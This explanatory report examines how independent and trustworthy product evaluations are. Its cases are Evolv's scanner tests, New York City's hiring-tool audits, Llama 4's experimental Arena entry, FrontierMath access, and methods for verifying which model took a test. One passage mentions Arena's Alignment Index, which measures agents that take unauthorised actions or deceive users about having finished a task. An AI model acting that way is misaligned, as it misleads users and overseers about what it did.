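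The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, without refunds for what they had already paid. Only schools and districts that had signed between April 1, 2022, and June 30, 2023, qualified. The order excluded those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more units, or deployed additional units more than 45 days after their first. It did not give hospitals or stadiums the right to cancel. Commissioner Holyoak objected even to this remedy, arguing that the FTC had no authority to change contracts in this kind of case.

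### Sales and lawsuits since the settlement

Evolv (2025) reported that 65 education customers, with 237 scanners, could have cancelled and that 92 percent of them stayed. The company lost about 24 units and $445,000 in annual revenue. Evolv presented this as a sign of the scanner's value. Some customers were no doubt content, but others may have kept it because they had no replacement ready. Renewals are weak evidence of how well a scanner detects knives, much as Epic's customer numbers were weak evidence of how well its model predicted sepsis.

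In September 2025, Army Times reported that staff at the National Museum of the Marine Corps, which has a $350,390 Evolv Express system, first heard of the FTC lawsuit from a reporter. Evolv told the newspaper that it shares outside test results with prospective customers, but declined to provide a copy. A veterans' hospital in Chicago had chosen a competitor, Xtract One, under a contract worth up to $1.3 million. Xtract One said it could not release its outside test results because of non-disclosure agreements.

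Investors also sued Evolv over its statements about the product, testing, contracts and accounting. The company agreed to pay $15 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). A judge preliminarily approved the settlement in April 2026, and the final hearing was set for September 24. In August the company gave notice of a proposed settlement in a separate case that shareholders had brought on Evolv's behalf.

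### Contract terms that would have exposed the problem

A buyer does not sign the agreement between the builder and the evaluator, but it can disregard a test if that agreement lacks certain terms. It can put other terms in its own purchase contract.

| Term | Likely effect in the Evolv case |
|---|---|
| The evaluator sends the full report directly to the buyer before purchase, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary | Columbus schools would have seen the knife score |
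| The evaluator may publish its findings; the builder may correct facts and request security redactions, but the evaluator decides | NCS4 could have kept a general warning about knives in the public report |
| The evaluator sets a required detection rate for each threat before the test, and reports each result with the number of trials | A failure on knives could not disappear into an average |
| The report states who paid, who wrote the criteria and what changes the builder requested | Readers could have judged the claim of independence |
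| The buyer may run a trial at its own entrance and cancel if the product misses agreed rates | Schools would have found the false alarms from laptops before committing for several years |

A right to publish, which evaluators of the most advanced AI models also have to negotiate, would have achieved little by itself here, because NCS4 helped prepare the shorter version and defended it afterwards. Direct delivery is the stronger protection because it doesn't depend on the evaluator being willing to criticise a paying client in public. It also addresses Evolv's concern about attackers.

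Evolv already accepts that some testers release their reports directly. Its current testing page lists a 2025 evaluation by a Department of Homeland Security laboratory and a 2024 one by the National Safe Skies Alliance, and "authorized entities" can request either report from the tester. But Evolv commissioned a 2024 test from Metrix NDT, and customers have to get that report from Evolv.

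## New York City's hiring-tool audits: employers relying on audits arranged by vendors

New York City has tried to define by law who counts as an independent evaluator. Since July 5, 2023, employers there may screen job applicants with certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results. No jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial software before. Employers are responsible for complying, but most lease these tools from vendors, which hold much of the data an auditor needs and may arrange the audit themselves.

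### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or make recommendations about candidates for a job or promotion, but only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

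Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses a tool. Two companies could lease the same résumé-ranking software, and only the one that gives the ranking more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Each company decides for itself whether its use is covered.

The yearly audit compares how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't have to cover age, disability, or whether the tool picks people who do the job well. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost $500 to $1,500 each, with each day of unlawful use counted as a separate violation.

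The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. An auditor is not independent if it has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. It is also not independent if, at any point during the audit, it has an employment relationship with the vendor or with an employer that wants to use the tool, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company.

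This definition would exclude a vendor's own staff and shareholders, but it doesn't stop the vendor from choosing and paying the auditor. Because the law requires a new audit every year, an auditor that keeps its client happy can hope for repeat work. The law didn't set up a register or licence for auditors, though state legislators have since taken up that remedy.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84.

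US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, under a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. A ratio that low can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination, and a higher one doesn't rule it out. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so under that law an employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.5 may keep using the tool if it publishes the figure.

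The auditor leaves applicants who don't state their race or sex out of the calculation and only has to report how many there were. The city's example has 250 of them. If 22 of those were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the white selection rate stayed the same, the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white one would fall from 0.84 to below 0.8.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can miss a disparity at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and half of each group lands above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, the selection rates are 14 percent for men and 6 percent for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.43.

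### How pooled data can hide one employer's problem

A vendor can combine applicants from many customers into one audit. The table shows an invented vendor. One of its customers, Employer X, has much worse results than the others.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.60 |
| All other customers | 390 of 800 (49%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 0.98 |
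| Pooled audit | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.90 |

Employer X could publish the pooled figure of 0.90, well above the warning level, even though its own ratio is 0.60. Every calculation would be correct, but averaging would hide the bad result, as it did with the knives in Evolv's report.

Under the city's rules, an employer may rely on an audit that uses other companies' data only if it gave the auditor data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool, according to National Law Review. The audit data will therefore include applicants from any employer that has used the tool and relies on the audit, but the auditor doesn't have to report them separately.

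Pooling employers' data has a legitimate purpose, because ratios based on few applicants are unstable. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would raise it to 0.90. An employer with few applicants might learn very little from its own data, while a pooled audit gives it some evidence about the tool. The sensible solution is to publish the pooled result and also give each employer its own result.

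*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants whose play resembles the employees'.

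Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then examined each position separately, counting it as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. By that standard, 10.6 percent of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of applications from Black applicants.

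This study shows that a pooled ratio can look acceptable even when many of the separate ratios are poor. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's worked example for this reason, because it appears to call for merging data from different employers and positions. The study did not examine audits under Local Law 144, and its data come from many countries and predate the law's enforcement. It also could not show whether any employer broke discrimination law, since an employer may be able to justify a test that has an adverse impact.

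### Few employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a job seeker could find the audits. In autumn 2023 they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool, based on the students' searches, their own checks and a survey of the employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

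These low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might use no automated tool, might have decided its tool was exempt, or might have chosen not to post an audit it has. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was also mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

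Some employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so only 13 of the 18 reports were different. Those reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which nine were below 0.8. The tools may treat groups fairly evenly, but there is reason to suspect that employers publish mainly the good results. Several auditors told the researchers' colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in the city.

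An employer with a bad audit result has a strong reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much costlier discrimination suit. The builder in the opening section was similarly selective when it commissioned five tests and released the best one, but here each employer decides separately.

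In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps in a larger collection of audits. They spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two years. Most audits reported no results suggesting a violation of the four-fifths rule, but when the researchers accounted for applicants with missing demographic data, they showed that many tools could violate it.

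Gerchick and colleagues also found that employers, vendors and news outlets described the audits as more complete than they were. An audit that reports a few ratios for some of the applicants can't prove that software is free from racial and gender bias, but news outlets initially reported that companies would have to provide such proof.

### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. Most approved of the law's aims but thought it did not work well. They complained most that it leaves employers free to declare a tool exempt, and some blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for its narrow definition of the tools it covers.

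The interviewees disagreed about what independence requires. Some thought an auditor could also advise its client on fixing the tool, while others compared this with financial auditing, where US law bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with. The researchers also heard that some employers had done audits in-house, reasoning that a different department was independent. This is hard to reconcile with the city's rule, which bars auditors who have an employment relationship with the employer.

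Auditors also struggled to get data. The law places no duty on vendors, so an employer and its auditor have to persuade the vendor to cooperate. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and described having to be aggressive to get records. Others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. An employer that signs such an agreement when it buys the tool may later be unable to meet its own legal duty.

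Even an auditor with access to data has to decide which records to use, and the interviewees found little guidance on this. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that their own firm would never do so. The interviews don't show how often this happens. Auditors also described clients filling gaps in their data with guesses. Some people inferred applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit, and one client with no data on gender assumed an even split because the US population is evenly split.

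These accounts come from a small group, and the researchers could not include every firm that had published an audit. They are still useful because the published summaries contain almost no information about how an auditor obtained or chose its data.

### Weak enforcement and a new commissioner

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), he called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

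The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The 17 may not all be violations, because the Comptroller, like the Cornell students, had difficulty establishing which tools the law covered. But the gap suggests that the department was missing violations it could have pursued. Enforcement most needs to reach employers that do not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, but the department had particular trouble in those cases, according to a summary of the Comptroller's audit republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

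The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In 2026, Sam Levine became its commissioner. He had led consumer protection at the FTC, the agency that sued Evolv. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. It also lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the department asks.

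Stronger enforcement could push more employers to commission and post audits. It would not fix the pooled data or the narrow measure, since an employer can comply fully and still publish an uninformative ratio. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Two audits that vendors commissioned earlier

Vendors were buying audits of hiring tools before any law required them. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early published audits and the incentives behind them. It argued that algorithms could make hiring fairer, but that nothing guaranteed that they would without meaningful standards.

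HireVue sells video interviews and other assessments that software scores. More than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 used its algorithms by 2023, according to Bommasani and colleagues. In January 2021 HireVue publicised an audit it had commissioned from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm. The audit covered HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career jobs, but not the ones it tailors to individual customers. ORCAA relied heavily on interviews about what might go wrong and for whom.

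HireVue announced that an audit by ORCAA had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. An HR manager who read only the announcement could easily think ORCAA had approved everything HireVue sold. But the audit would have given a bank no evidence about a customised assessment it used to hire experienced managers.

The audit of pymetrics was more technical. The company claimed that it checked every model against the four-fifths rule before release and retrained any that failed. In summer 2020 a team at Northeastern University tested that claim and reported the results in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues). According to a summary by Bommasani and colleagues, the team inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

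The company funded the audit, and *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the academic paper about it by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, has eight authors, four of whom were company employees. In defence of their safeguards, the Northeastern researchers say on their page *Algorithm Audits* that they aim for as much transparency as possible so that people can have confidence in the results. They also put the audit report on their own website. This is a real advantage over the Evolv test, because an employer could read what the auditors had found without asking the vendor.

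The audit was open, but it covered only how pymetrics built its models. A model that passes a check in training may not produce the same ratio among the people who later apply for a particular job. The 2026 study looked at those applicants and found adverse impact in about one position in ten. This finding doesn't contradict the audit. The models could have passed every check before release and then produced worse ratios in use, perhaps because the applicants differed from the people in the company's test data.

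Neither study established whether people who play the games well also do the job well, which employers presumably want to know before buying the tool.

In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) told customers, "we proactively debias each of our algorithms", and compared an AI audit to the safety tests a new car undergoes before anyone drives it. The comparison fits New York's audits poorly because they have no pass mark and because a hiring tool's results depend heavily on who applies and for which job.

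Yet pymetrics deserves some credit for the later evidence against its models, because it gave Bommasani and colleagues its application records under an agreement that barred it from editing, restricting or vetoing their research. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from giving similar access, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring it.

### What an employer can check for itself

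ORCAA and the Northeastern team would probably both have passed the city's independence test, since neither had built the tool it examined or is known to have owned a share of the vendor. Those audits were limited mostly by their scope, which the test does not address. Under Local Law 144, the companies still choose the auditor, and the employer still decides whether its tool needs an audit. The law's requirement to publish audit results is more useful to a buyer, but only when employers comply.

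Unlike Epic's and Evolv's customers, an employer can do the basic calculation without access to the vendor's model. If it knows which applicants the tool recommended, and enough applicants have stated their race and sex, it can work out the impact ratio for each position in a spreadsheet. It can use the cut-off it actually applies instead of the median. For positions with few applicants, it can combine several years of similar hiring and treat the result with caution.

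Before signing the purchase contract, an employer should ask for terms that give it every applicant's score and recommendation, permission to share them with an auditor of its choice, and separate results for its own applicants in any audit that pools data from several employers. These terms should be settled in advance because the city's law doesn't require the vendor to supply the data later. The employer should also involve its lawyers before calculating impact ratios, since a ratio below 0.8 in its files could later become evidence against it.

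## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: when the version tested is not the version sold

A company choosing a language model can consult a free public ranking that is based on millions of votes from strangers and that no vendor has to commission. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. In April 2025 Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place, but people had voted on a different version from the one Meta released.

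### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. It chooses ratings so that the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other. If the ratings are R_A and R_B, then

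P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model with a 20-point lead should win 53 percent of the time, and one with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent. Because the method accounts for the strength of each opponent, two models can be compared even if they have never been matched against each other.

Buyers have good reasons to look at Arena. Visitors keep writing new requests, so a builder can't simply train its model on the answers. Voters don't know whose model they are judging. The sample is also large. In *$100M in eight months*, a message to users, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors by mid-2026.

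But the votes measure which answer visitors like. Someone who asks about a medical bill may prefer a confident answer to a correct one, and few visitors have an adjuster's expertise. Arena has added products that rely less on votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks agents on signals such as how often users have to correct them. Some of these signals depend on an AI judge, which can have its own biases. Arena's *Product Changelog* also lists AutoEvals, which uses models trained on past votes to predict what people would prefer. It lists an Alignment Index too, which measures how often agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or deceive users about having finished a task.

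### Arena's customers

Arena sells services to the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, which gives model builders and other businesses detailed analyses of how its visitors judge their models. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI as users of Arena's evaluations. Annualised revenue passed $30 million in December 2025 and reached $100 million by June 2026. The chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October 2026 the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

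This conflict of interest is milder than the one in the Evolv test, because builders do not pay for a place on the public leaderboard. Still, LMArena earns so much from builders that it has a reason not to upset the largest ones. When it launched the paid service, it promised to keep the leaderboard free and to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Those commitments don't require it to disclose what each ranked builder pays, or to keep the staff who sell evaluations separate from those who run the ranking. A buyer who classifies evaluators by their contracts would now count Arena as a second-party evaluator of its customers' models.

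### Meta's experimental entry

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Meta's announcement cited the model's high Arena score. Users were confused because the model they had didn't seem better than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, one likely reason was that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

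Meta had partly disclosed this. Its announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, and the entry's name ended in "Experimental". But LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

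The votes were probably genuine. The experimental version gave long, chatty answers full of emoji, and visitors liked them. But a buyer who chose Llama 4 for its rank would have installed a model that placed 30 positions lower.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules had given a few large builders an unfair advantage. They combined records of about 2 million battles (Arena's term for its comparisons) from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 builders. To find models that builders were testing under codenames, they also collected 5,800 battles that included models' answers about their identity.

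*The Leaderboard Illusion* counts 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested between January and March 2025. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding. Arena reported each variant's score privately to the builder, which could then choose to publish only the best one. The paper found no private variants from academic labs. The abstract of its conference version keeps the figure of 27 but attributes it only to "one provider".

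The researchers also had a conflict of interest. Several work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in unusually few battles. The paper discloses this, and its other authors come from universities and a non-profit institute.

The paper also found that large builders got more Arena data. A builder that serves its own model can see what visitors ask it, which is useful for training. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2 and 20.4 percent of all the data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 percent. In the researchers' experiments, raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70 percent lifted a model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena requests, but helped little on other tasks. A builder can therefore improve a model's rank without making the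 model much better at a buyer's work.

Arena disputed most of these findings in a published reply.

| Finding in the paper | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can add about 100 points to a score | The number comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread; the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades as fresh votes arrive |
| Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069 | Their margins of error overlap, so this is ordinary noise |
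| An unstated policy let a few preferred builders test many variants | The testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to all; Cohere itself tested nine models in early 2025 |
| Fully open-source models received about 9 percent of the data | Open models of all kinds account for 40.9 percent |
| Training on Arena data can more than double a win rate | ArenaHard has 500 fixed requests and an AI judge, with no human votes |
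| Large builders' models appear in more battles | Arena shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors |

Arena is right that ArenaHard is only a substitute for its own ranking, although the paper reports a 98.6 percent correlation between the two. The dispute about open models is mostly about what to count as open, since the paper's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure.

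LMArena's defence of its testing policy is less convincing. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* let builders test unreleased models anonymously. But in its reply, LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that builders may test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier version was unclear on this point.

Cohere had entered the same model twice to see how much luck could affect the results, and four other models ranked between the two copies. A builder that published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving its model, even though the margins of error overlapped.

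### The best of 27 tries

A short calculation explains most of the disagreement over whether private testing adds 11 points or 100. Suppose a builder enters N variants that are all equally good, with a true rating of μ. Each variant gets a limited number of votes, so its measured rating is μ plus a random error. Assume the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The highest measured rating will then average

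μ + c_N σ

where c_N is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x, the probability that all N do is Φ(x)^N. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest draw, and averaging x over that density gives

c_N = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and the integral runs over all values of x. A computer can work out the values.

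| Variants tested (N) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The best of 27 equally good variants will therefore score about two standard deviations above their true score. As a rough check, the median of the highest score is x standard deviations above the true score, where Φ(x)^27 equals one half and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. This makes Φ(x) about 0.975 and x about 1.95.

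Cohere's identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. If all 27 variants have a true rating of 1,300, the highest score among them will average about 1,320 and has a 99 percent chance of being at least 1,310. A model with a 20-point lead wins only 53 percent of the time, but that lead could move it up several places where many models have similar ratings.

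More votes reduce the error. After 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, the standard deviation is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. Arena's estimate of 11 points for the effect of luck alone is therefore reasonable.

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with different scores. Their paper puts the resulting gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, so neither figure is a dependable estimate. When variants really differ, the winner is usually both better and luckier than the rest. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 10, the combined standard deviation is √(15² + 10²), or about 18. The top scorer among 27 variants would then be about 36 points above the average,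 with roughly 25 of those points reflecting real quality and 11 reflecting luck.

Arena argues that helping builders find their best model is good. This is true of the 25 points if the builder sells the winning variant and the buyer wants what Arena's voters like. With Llama 4, the builder did not sell the winning variant. A fall from second place to 32nd is hard to explain by luck in the vote count, so the difference between the two versions probably mattered much more than the number of variants tried.

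Publishing every result would let readers correct for luck. If they could see 27 scores spread between 1,280 and 1,320, they would have reason to doubt the top one. Another correction is to score the winner again using only new votes. The errors in those votes are independent of the errors that made the variant win, so the new score is right on average. Adding the new votes to the old ones reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If luck raised a variant's score by 20 points over its first 1,200 votes, the score would still be about 7.5 points too high after another 2,000.

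### Arena's current rules

In May 2025, LMArena began marking a score as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the builder had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. A builder that tested exactly 10 variants could still raise its score by about one and a half standard deviations without a label. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, drops that threshold. Any score that relies on pre-release votes is preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive, though the policy doesn't specify the number or whether Arena then discards the old votes.

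Builders may still test several variants and see the results privately. Arena has not adopted the paper's main recommendation, to publish every score permanently, or its suggestion of a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time. It did start a public list of retired models, which the paper also recommended.

Arena has also responded to the Llama 4 problem. A builder that wants a score listed before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the right one. Arena's April 2026 policy still let a builder choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each request) used to test a public model. The current policy omits the sentence that allowed this.

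A buyer has to check which settings Arena tested, even when the builder is honest. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists separate entries for Claude Opus 5 at "High" and "Max" reasoning effort. A vendor might advertise the Max rank but run the cheaper setting in its product. The company hosting a model can matter too. In August 2026, Arena switched one image model's scores from an outside host's service to the model's native one.

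### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A builder can also gain an advantage by seeing the test in advance. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. Epoch AI did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known that OpenAI was involved.

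Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open. It said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 was announced, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors sooner. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI also prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so it could check the results itself.

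In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got a score of about 10 percent. The December result came from an earlier version that used more computing power, and Epoch AI used a different selection of problems, so the difference in scores doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But buyers faced a problem similar to the one with Llama 4, because the announced score belonged to a system that nobody could buy.

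### Proving which model took the test

Arena's rule about identical models depends on trusting the builder. Cryptography can replace some of that trust, and the simplest method is a commitment to the model's weights. The builder runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. The builder publishes the fingerprint before the test, and anyone who later has the weights can recompute it to check that they match.

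Fingerprinting is quick, since even a very large model takes minutes to hash. It would have worked well for Llama 4 if Arena had run Meta's entry on its own computers, because Arena could then have compared the entry's fingerprint with that of the downloadable model. But the buyer of a closed model never holds the weights, so a fingerprint alone can't show the buyer which model is answering its requests. Unless the fingerprint also covers the system prompt and settings, the builder can also change the model's behaviour without changing the fingerprint.

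Secure hardware can connect the fingerprint to a running model. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues propose running evaluations inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that even its owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The process works roughly like this:

1. The builder and the evaluator agree on a testing program that both can inspect.
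2. The protected area loads the program. The hardware computes a fingerprint of what it loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. Both sides check the signature. The builder then sends its weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends its questions the same way, so neither sees the other's material.
4. The program runs the test and produces a signed record that links the score to fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the program.
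5. When a customer uses the model later, the hardware running it can sign the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded. The customer's software compares this with the fingerprint in the test record.

A system like this could have tested OpenAI's model on FrontierMath without showing OpenAI the problems. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu and colleagues found that confidential computing slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7 percent. Outside evaluation, Apple already uses hardware attestation to ensure that iPhones send private AI requests only to servers running software Apple has published.

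The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the hardware. In 2024, researchers showed that someone with physical access and about $10 of equipment could defeat the protections in AMD server processors with an attack called BadRAM, and AMD had to issue a fix. Physical access is a particular concern because builders often control the machines that run their models. A test in a data centre that neither the builder nor the evaluator runs would be safer.

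### Proofs without special hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs replace trust in a chip with mathematics. They let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply them to test results. (A zkSNARK is a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.)

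The builder first commits to the model's weights and translates the model's calculations into a form the proof system can handle, essentially a very long list of additions and multiplications. For each public test question, it computes the model's answer and a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. It then combines these proofs into a certificate for the overall score, which a buyer can check without seeing the weights or rerunning the test. The builder can later attach the same kind of proof to an answer it gives a customer, which would show that the customer is using the model that took the test.

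Generating the proofs takes a lot of computing. South and colleagues demonstrated their method on a range of real models and found that the amount of computing needed varied with the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took just under 15 minutes to prove one full calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 1,000 test questions would take about ten days on one machine, and the most advanced models are much larger. Secure hardware is therefore more practical for large models today, even though it requires more trust.

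Both methods can show that a particular model gave certain answers to certain questions, which would have exposed the switch between the two versions of Llama 4. Neither method would stop a builder from testing 27 variants, obtaining 27 valid certificates and publishing only the best one. To prevent that, the builder would have to register every test before running it. A proof also can't show that a model never saw the questions in training, which is a serious gap when the questions are public.

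A proof also cannot make a test relevant. The insurer would learn little about how the agent handles its scanned medical notes from a score on typed motor claims, even if that score were proven.

### Checking the model behind an interface

Most buyers send requests to a model's builder or a reseller rather than run the model themselves, and either company could switch the model without telling them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues list four likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a version with extra training, and a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and 70 at 8 bits, so a provider can save a lot of money by quantising it. Substitution isn't always deliberate, and a quantised copy may work nearly as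 well as the original.

A buyer can check whether a service has substituted a different model by sending the same requests to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then testing whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to Llama models and found that 11 of 31 commercial services gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The differences don't prove fraud, but customers who had relied on tests of the original model were getting a service that behaved differently.

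Cai and colleagues found that comparisons of text alone often miss subtle changes such as quantisation, and work less well when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests or recognises the test questions and answers them with the genuine model. The probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word reveal more, but many services don't provide them. The paper therefore discusses secure hardware as a stronger solution.

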